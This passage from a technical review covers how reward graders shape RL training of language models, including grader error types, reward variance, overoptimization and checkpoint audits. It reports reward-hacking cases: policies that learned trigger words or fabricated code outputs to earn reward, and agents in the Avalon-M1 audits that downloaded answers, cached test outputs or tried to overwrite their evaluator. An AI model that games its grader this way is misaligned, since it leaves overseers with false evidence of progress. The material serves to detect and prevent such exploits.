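All this effort assumes that a grader that agrees better with people will train a better policy. The evidence supports that only roughly.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained a family of small models to compare answers with references. GPT-4o labelled each answer in the test set twice, and then people marked every one. The 7-billion-parameter version judged 97.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 65.9% for the rule-based Math-Verify. However, Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

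Part of the explanation is that the 32-point lead came largely from questions that Math-Verify wasn't built for, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. On mathematics, the scores were 96.4% and 86.7%. A policy can also adapt to a strict grader. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their final answers in a box so that Math-Verify would accept them. Learning the expected format reduces the number of false negatives.

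Other experiments show a clearer benefit from better graders. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using several graders. Training with the two weaker model judges, which were 61% and 81% accurate on the ordinary test set, made the policy worse, while training with the two stronger ones, at 92% and 95%, improved it. *CompassVerifier* (2025) also reports that training with its specialised grader produced better policies than training with Math-Verify or general models.

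Accuracy can therefore screen out bad graders. A judge that is wrong about a fifth of the time on a balanced test may do harm. Training began to help somewhere between 81% and 92% accuracy, at least for that policy. Above that range, a difference of a few points is a poor basis for choosing a grader, because it matters more whether the policy can learn to trigger the remaining errors. Huang and colleagues found that their most accurate grader was easy to trick, and they advise choosing graders that give a verdict without written reasoning. These graders also held up better in training.

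The link is even weaker for open-ended answers. Viswanathan and colleagues compared their checklist judge with two leading reward models on RewardBench, which tests how often a grader picks the better of two responses. They then used each grader to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | Checklist judge | Skywork | ArmoRM | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 80.7 | 89.9 | 76.8 | – |
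| RewardBench, safety | 71.4 | 93.0 | 90.5 | – |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 88.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 | – |
| After training: IFEval | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 77.3 |
| After training: InFoBench | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| After training: FollowBench | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| After training: Arena-Hard | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| After training: AlpacaEval | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 33.5 |

Skywork beat the checklist judge in every RewardBench category shown, yet training with it made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench, two tests of following detailed instructions. The checklist judge was the only grader that improved all five results. But Skywork's policy was far ahead on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, so the checklist judge's advantage is partly limited to what checklists measure. Neither reward model was tested on whether it could detect when a response had skipped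 one of six instructions, which is the distinction the policy needed to learn.

The team trained the model with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. They kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences, so training excluded the pairs with closer scores. GRPO would have used the judge's scores for every rollout, and the three graders might have ranked differently.

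### Why the spread of rewards matters

There is also a theoretical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy, as RewardBench measures it, depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the average squared distance between the rewards of a policy's answers to a prompt and their mean. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

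(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The result holds for any reward one cares about, including the true one, and however accurate the grader is. Learning could be arbitrarily slow even with a grader that ranks every answer perfectly, if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The policy could learn a good answer quickly from a much less accurate grader that gave that answer a clearly higher score.

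To test this, they treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained several other models to imitate it. They also made a version that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
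| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked answers perfectly but squeezed their scores together trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but uninformative, and the researchers say the negative correlation with accuracy would not hold in general.

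Accuracy matters more in longer runs. When the model was trained on an imitation of the true reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that reward model's own score most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, which is another reason to distrust a single leaderboard.

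The main experiments used a method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't rescale rewards within each group. If the grader compresses all the scores for one prompt by the same factor, rescaling would undo the compression, so this failure should be milder with GRPO. But rescaling would also enlarge the grader's random errors.

A designer can check for this with the same human marks. The grader scores eight rollouts on each of 50 tasks, and the designer counts the groups whose eight scores are all equal, since they give GRPO no training signal. For each remaining group, a person reads the highest- and lowest-scored answers without knowing which is which and picks the better one. A judge that rates nearly everything 8 out of 10 will fail the first check, and one that gives widely different scores because of wording will fail the second. Skywork might have failed the second on two acceptable sentences containing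 the word "dense", which it scored 33 and 8.

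## How grading errors change what the model learns

Comparing a grader's marks with human marks gives its false positive and false negative rates, but graders with the same rates can affect training very differently. Some errors only slow learning, while others teach the policy a habit that ruins its work. The simplest case is a grader that errs at random.

### Random errors

Suppose a grader rewards 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, with chance alone deciding which. A wrong answer then earns 0.2 on average and a right one earns 0.9. Right answers still earn more, by 0.7 instead of the full 1 that a perfect grader would give. In general, a right answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate, so the gap is

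J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

In statistics, J is called Youden's index. The grader that passed 43% of bad answers and failed 8% of good ones has a J of 0.49. A grader that passes every answer has a J of 0, as does one that decides by coin toss.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels whatever right and wrong answers earn alike, so only the gap between them matters. In large groups, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J therefore sets the direction of learning:

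- Above zero, right answers become more common, and the policy eventually gets as good as it would with a perfect grader. With a J of 0.5, this takes roughly twice as long.
- At zero, training has no direction and the policy drifts.
- Below zero, wrong answers take over.

The prediction of full recovery assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. With such a penalty, the policy settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J moves that point towards lower accuracy, and further training doesn't correct this.

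To test the theory, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test results as the true verdicts and flipped them at chosen rates during training. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
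| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. With grading error rates of 20% and 10%, the policy gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for a perfect grader. The evidence that policies trained with noisy graders eventually catch up is weaker, because the runs were too short to show whether they would.

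The two graders with a J of 0.3 gave different results, and the standard deviation suggests why. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 if they are all false positives. Dividing by the smaller number makes the advantage gap more than twice as large. On a problem that the policy solves 87% of the time, the figures are reversed. At equal J, false positives therefore do more harm on hard tasks, where the policy has most to learn. (Rad and colleagues point instead to their result for late training, but that result favors graders without false negatives.)

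### Why two models reacted so differently

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards for whole questions, so every wrong answer to an affected question earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. They trained with PPO, the older method that uses a second network, and without a drift penalty. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to 0 with only 30% of questions flipped.

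J doesn't explain either model's result well. Flipping 40% of rewards gives a J of 0.2, which should make learning about five times slower, but Qwen's score levelled off within the same 150 steps. Flipping 30% gives a J of 0.4, which should have slowed Llama's learning without destroying its performance.

A second experiment helps explain Qwen's tolerance. The team rewarded Qwen for using up to 40 stock reasoning phrases, such as "first I need to", and ignored its answers. Qwen still peaked at 70.2% on MATH-500, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to answer. If a reward that does not depend on the answer can produce most of the improvement, a score of 72.0% is weak evidence that Qwen learned mathematics from noisy rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise finds that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well the model already handles the task.

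Even random grading errors can hurt performance in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on code in which flipping the grades of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping the grades of 10% of individual rollouts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another experiment, with a drift penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. A team with a fixed training budget may never see the recovery that the theory predicts.

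### Planting errors in an arithmetic grader

Real graders rarely err at random. A grader that rejects 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2 will do so every time, and the policy can learn to write fractions. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues added such errors to an otherwise perfect grader. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always tell whether an answer was correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question.

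Some of the planted errors were random, while others depended on the answer. One grader rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, another accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, and others accepted any response containing a particular word. The team then tested the trained policies on 500 new questions.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
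| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training followed four patterns. In the ideal pattern, the grader makes almost no errors and accuracy rises steadily. In a delay, accuracy lags but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls too low. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes to almost nothing. Random errors and false negatives mostly caused delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with a grader that rejected half its right answers. False positives that depended on the answer caused the plateaus and collapses.

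When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policies learned to open with "Certainly!" and then work through the sum as before. When it was "python", they learned to write a short program followed by a made-up output, because they had no way to run the code. For the sum above, the right answer is 79.637, but the policy's made-up output was about −33.054. Every such response earned the full reward, so training reinforced the made-up numbers too.

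J also explains why the "Certainly" run stalled. Once nearly every response contained the word, the grader accepted nearly every wrong answer, so the false positive rate was close to 1 and J was close to 0. Rewards within each group were uniform, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. J fell even though the grader's rules stayed the same, because J depends on what the policy writes. A grader can therefore have a J close to 1 before training and still ruin the policy later.

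### How common the habit is and whether it helps

The outcome depended largely on how often the untrained policy already showed the rewarded habit and on whether responses with the habit tended to be right. The first factor matters because training can reinforce only what appears in rollouts. Egashira and colleagues measure the second with the conditional advantage, the average advantage of responses with the habit when a perfect grader scores them. Suppose two of four rollouts are right, so the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears only in the two right rollouts has a conditional advantage of +1. If it appears in one right and one wrong rollout, the value is 0.

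The team trained OLMo 51 times, each time making the grader accept a different three-word phrase. These four runs are typical:

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage. The rarer one died out before it could spread, because the policy was also rewarded for right answers, which seldom contained it. The more common one took over, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions ("Please reason step by step") without answering. Phrases that tended to appear in right answers spread even when they were rare, and accuracy plateaued.

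The effect also depends on how reliably the grader rewards the trick. When the grader accepted "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps but ended below its usual level. At 50%, the policies did not learn the trick, and training was nearly normal.

A grader with a lower error rate can train a worse policy. The team restricted the grader that accepted near misses to those on one side of the right answer, either too high or too low. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained policies did worse, especially OLMo. Accepting near misses on both sides rewards the policy for being roughly right, while accepting them on only one side pushes it to overshoot or undershoot.

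By contrast, the policies could usually learn to avoid false negatives. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a long delay. A policy can find such a workaround only if the grader accepts some form of the correct answer. If the grader rejects every answer on a subject, the policy gets no signal to learn from on that subject.

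Using a correct grader on some training steps helped. When one step in ten used it, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps. The policies usually still kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with right answers.

The patterns held over three seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. However, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the grader that ruined the other models did not harm it. Whether a grading error is harmful therefore depends on the policy being trained. The experiment used one simple task and errors far cruder than most real ones, so it doesn't show how often ordinary graders cause the same damage.

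### Weak code tests that did little harm

A test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so weak tests also produce errors that depend on the answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the harm using the MBPP exercises, which have about three tests each, and an extended version that adds roughly a hundred more per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 exercises with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, using five seeds of 400 steps each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, including the rule that a held-out loss of less than 1.5 points would count as acceptable.

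The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. The policy trained on them was only 0.2 points behind on 292 held-out exercises graded with the extra tests. The upper 95% bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well within the limit.

Some of the inflation came from faults in the extra tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 rollouts that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 48% were definitely wrong, which means more than 1,300 wrong programs had been rewarded. Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests, such as invalid inputs.

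The policy did not learn to collect more of these rewards. Their share stayed flat over the 400 steps, and it did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although one of those comparisons had less than an even chance of detecting a four-point rise. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. The largest group of wrong programs came from a single exercise, and all 55 were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. The share probably stayed flat because each weak test suite accepts different mistakes. A program that wrongly passes one exercise doesn't help on the next, whereas "Certainly" earned the reward on every question.

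The experiment's small scale is a serious limitation. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. Both versions of the reward raised scores on held-out MBPP exercises by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce. A larger policy in a longer run might learn habits that get incorrect code past many weak test suites. The result does agree with the SWE-Gym experiment, where adding tests made little difference to held-out scores.

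Zhang also found a way to locate the errors before training that takes little compute. A designer can sample 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and calculate what share of those that pass the original tests fail the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded rollouts during training. Eighteen of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the false positives, so repairing a few test suites could remove many of them.

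### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

Sometimes the grader works but the answer key is wrong. On such a question, a right answer always earns 0. If the policy's wrong answers match the key 30% of the time, they earn 0.3 on average, so J for that question is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Averaging J over the whole dataset can hide negative values like this one.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a particularly bad case, in which the wrong answers in the key came from the model's own mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. With 10% of the answers in the key wrong, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with a clean key. With all of them wrong, it was 9.8 points lower, about as low as when they rewarded the model just for putting an answer in a box.

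The model earned a 149% higher average reward from the all-wrong key than from the clean one, because it already tended to give the answers in the all-wrong key. Training therefore made it more confident in its mistakes and less likely to try other answers. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each. Keys filled with random numbers did more damage, leaving the model 7 to 28 points below its untrained score.

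An earlier study had reported that training on entirely wrong answers lowered the MATH-500 score by less than 5 points. Zhu and Kang examined its data and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some questions had several valid answers but the key listed only one; in other cases, the equivalence check had failed. Once they removed the right answers, the drop was 9 points.

The same team also studied mistakes made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This is probably the most useful result for a designer, because the errors were real and the models were large.

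Changing the training algorithm did not make up for wrong answer keys. With half the mathematics keys wrong, models trained with five variants of GRPO all scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data. One variant corrects for known error rates, but it fell short even when the researchers supplied the true rates. It assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be marked wrong, whereas a wrong key rejects right answers to the same question every time and leaves other questions unaffected.

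### Why the type of error matters more than the rate

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi argue that the type of error matters more than the error rate, and most of the apparent contradictions fit that view.

| Error | What the policy can do | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Nothing | Slower learning, and a lower score on a fixed budget |
| Rejects certain forms of answer | Learn another form | Delay |
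| Accepts a habit on every task | Adopt the habit | Plateau or collapse |
| Weak tests on particular tasks | Pass those tasks wrongly | Inflated training reward, with little held-out loss so far |
| Wrong keys that match its own mistakes | Repeat the mistakes | Accuracy falls as the share of wrong keys rises |

The disagreement is partly about wording. Lv and colleagues call their model robust after it lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped. Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive after losses starting at just over 3 points with half the keys wrong. Lv and colleagues compare the loss with a gain of about 70 points from a very low start, while Zhu and Kang compare their results with clean training. The comparison with clean training is the relevant one for a designer deciding whether to pay for better data.

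Evidence that habits can cause collapse also comes from experiments without planted errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when a policy trained against a judge that approved stock opening phrases, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In the rubric experiment with a weak medical grader, false credit also made up a growing share of the apparent gains.

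The error rate still matters within each type of error. Having 10% of the answer keys wrong did much less harm than having all of them wrong, and "python" was harmless when it worked only half the time. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most used mathematical tasks, and few used models above 32 billion parameters. The pattern may differ in other model families, since Llama collapsed under random flips.

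A designer can look for dangerous habits in the answers that people have already marked. In the earlier sample of 200, 65% of the answers were good and the grader passed 75%. Suppose 16 answers contain the sentence "I have verified this result", and the grader passed 14 of them although only four were good. Answers with that sentence then earn a reward 88% of the time but are good only 25% of the time. Because the sentence already appears in 8% of answers, training would probably spread it. The designer should change the grader's prompt before the run starts.

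This check can miss rarer habits. A habit that appears in 1% of rollouts has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200, but a training run that grades 512 rollouts per step would reward it about five times in the first step.

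## Telling real improvement from a rising score

The training reward rises both when the policy gets better at the task and when it learns to trigger the grader's errors. In the medical run with a weak rubric grader, for example, the reward kept climbing after the reference panel's score had levelled off. To tell real improvement from grader errors, the designer needs other measurements during the run and a fair comparison after it.

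### When the true score turns down

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two scores diverge. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of responses, then trained policies against the smaller models.

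They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log-probability it gives them minus the log-probability the starting policy gives them. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score in reinforcement learning followed

true score = d × (α − β ln d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. There the curve was

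true score = d × (α − βd)

In both formulas, α sets the early rise and β sets the later decline. The first curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the second at d = α/(2β).

The table shows reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration. It sets the training score equal to d because that score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d in the experiments.

| KL divergence | Training score | True score |
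|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 144 | 12.0 | 0.07 |

Someone who keeps the checkpoint with the highest training score would pick the last row and lose nearly all of the improvement.

A designer should expect a gap between the training score and the reference score. Suppose the training score is the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of every point gained is then noise, but the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can't explain the decline they saw. A designer should start investigating when the reference score stops rising.

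In the same experiments, larger reward models and more preference data gave better true scores. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping earlier, although this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

Later work supports the general pattern more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Not every imperfect grader produces a decline, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every score. Selecting by its scores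 does no harm because it still ranks responses perfectly, even though the scores themselves are wrong.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes about ln M, more optimization brings no more true improvement. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Their measurements fit this well, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings, and they tested the law by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, without training a policy.

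### What to check at every checkpoint

No formula gives the peak for a new grader in advance, so the designer has to watch for it. Before the run, the designer sets aside a fixed sample of tasks, perhaps 200, and repeats four steps at every checkpoint:

1. Run the current policy on the sample, score the answers with both the training grader and the reference grader, and plot the two scores together.
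2. Measure the training grader's false positive and false negative rates again on these new answers, with people marking some of them.
3. Read the answers with the highest rewards, some random ones, and any large cluster with exactly the same score.
4. Record the average length, the share of answers that the grader could not read, and the share of rollouts that crashed.

The second step is necessary because the error rates measured before training describe answers that the policy may no longer write. (The exploitation rate from the rubric experiments is one way to follow this.)

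The checks have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases planted in a judge. In another, policies settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. A team that checked only every 200 steps could miss the whole change. One clean check also doesn't rule out later exploitation, because policies that could overwrite their evaluator sometimes tried, failed, gave up and later succeeded.

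Another test is to reword the policy's answers and grade them again. When researchers did this with a policy trained against a grader of reasoning steps, 43% of its reward gain disappeared. A designer can have a model reword 50 high-scoring answers, check that their meaning hasn't changed, and regrade them. A large drop in score suggests that the policy has learned phrases that raise the grader's scores.

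Entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are, is a poor substitute for these checks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that making a policy more confident and less varied doesn't by itself improve it.

### Audits during the Avalon-M1 run

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, give an unusually detailed account of such monitoring. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments, each with its own tasks, tools and grader. Every one to three days they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, with four kinds of check:

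- Rules that should never be broken. They looked for sessions with two final results, results accepted after the end, and rewards that weren't finite numbers.
- Crashes. They counted the sessions lost to errors in the environment or the servers.
- Suspicious text. They searched commands and outputs for reads of the grader's files, downloads from code-hosting sites, and feedback that contained parts of the answer.
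- Scores. They looked for many sessions with one exact score, and for the three best sessions in each environment they rebuilt the submitted work from the edit history and checked what it did.

The score check found a problem in an environment where agents build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with a score of exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input got the same score, which was 75% of the best legitimate score.

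In another environment, agents wrote a graphics driver, and failure was the correct result in 93% of the visible tests of one function. The three best drivers scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from a function that always failed. The best driver that didn't use this trick scored 0.37. A function that always fails can have high plain accuracy, but its Youden's J is 0. Zarov and colleagues adopted J and similar corrections, and they recommend testing every grader on submissions that are empty, give a constant output or always fail, all of which should score about zero.

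Rebuilding the top sessions exposed tricks that would not have been visible from the score alone. One "Rust" server just started a server written in Python. An agent asked to build a C compiler ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table. The grader retested submissions on altered programs, but it changed only names and spacing, so the table still handled all 518 of them. That submission scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

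Crashes matter because an environment may report them as scores of 0. If long sessions crash more often, the policy will learn to stop early. Audits have to continue after a repair. When the team removed the later fixes from one collection's code history, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the answer from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

The audits led to 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was feedback that revealed some form of the reference answer. Some of the new defences also blocked legitimate work, which is a good reason to confirm each finding in the raw logs before acting on it, as the team did.

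### The random-reward control

Even when scores on held-out tasks really improve, the grader may not be the cause. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five kinds of reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
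| A wrong answer the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The model rewarded for correct answers scored 29.1 points higher than the untrained model, but 7.7 points higher than a model trained with random rewards. A team that made only the first comparison would credit its grader with the whole gain.

Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse with random rewards. The effect also shrank on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models. Rewards that ignored the correct answer changed Qwen's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

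Part of the apparent gain came from a low starting score. Making Qwen begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by some of the same researchers, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task added 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular reinforcement learning papers and found that most reported starting scores well below the official or standardized ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly tested. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original paper, notes that critics put Qwen's starting score at 64.3%. From that score, the gains would be 14.2 points with correct rewards and 6.5 with random ones.

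A team should therefore try several reasonable prompts and answer formats on the untrained model, and use its best result as the baseline.

### Why random rewards sometimes help

Shao and colleagues attribute Qwen's gain from random rewards to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Random rewards don't favor any behavior, so this asymmetry can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers included code. Without clipping, the gain was no longer reliable, but runs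 varied so much that some still improved by chance.

The second explanation is contamination, since Qwen could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same memorization in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. On a newer benchmark, though, it found a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Memorization is unlikely to explain that gain, which more plausibly came from learning to set out solutions in a standard way.

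Chen and colleagues calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a useful training signal, and report that random rewards also improve Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model. A model that is usually right writes few wrong answers, so random rewards rarely reinforce them.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training on web text and a slightly later one that had also trained on some more selective data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. After training on answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the gains were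 2.9 and 13.7, respectively. Answer quality can't explain the difference between the two versions, since they trained on the same answers, and the gains can't come from memorized benchmark answers because the problems were new.

This may not conflict with the finding by Wu and colleagues that random rewards gave Qwen no reliable improvement on fresh arithmetic problems, since most of the OLMo runs hardly improved either. The cause is still unresolved, but a designer can run the control without knowing it.

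### Variation between training runs

The OLMo experiment also shows how misleading one run can be. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounted for 66.5 of the 72 points the 16 runs gained in total, and the other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points.

The standard error of a test score doesn't include the variation between training runs. To measure that, the team needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose three runs of a method gain 1, 4 and 7 points. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so the standard error is 3 ÷ √3 ≈ 1.7. With only three runs, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, from −3.5 to +11.5 points, so the method might add nothing.

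An average can also hide that some runs succeeded and others collapsed. Training only a few runs can miss the collapses entirely. One judge made five runs out of ten collapse, and at that rate a team that trains three runs has a one in eight chance of seeing no collapse. A team should report every run's result, including the collapsed ones.

### Choosing the checkpoint

The choice of checkpoint should depend on development tasks and the reference grader's score, by a rule that the team fixes before training. Every method in a comparison should also get the same number of checkpoints. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 2 points, the highest will look about 3.7 points better than it really is. With five checkpoints the figure is 2.3. A method with more checkpoints would win by 1.4 points for no good reason. (Errors on the same tasks partly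 move together, so the real advantage is usually smaller.)

The best checkpoint also depends on how the model will be used. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that on tests of medium difficulty, later training maintained or improved the rate of success within a few attempts but reduced the rate within many attempts. A later checkpoint might therefore suit a support agent, while an earlier one might suit a system that samples hundreds of programs and tests them all.

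### Abilities and problems that training loses

Training on one skill can damage others that the reward doesn't measure. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training a small Llama model with uncorrected grading errors cut its score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9. A development set with only the target task would not have shown this drop.

A regression suite should cover everything users still need, such as following a format or refusing a dangerous request. If the suite has 100 tasks that the old policy reliably passes, a new policy that fails such tasks 3% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least one. A single failure could be due to chance, so the team should rerun that task several times with both policies before attributing the failure to training.

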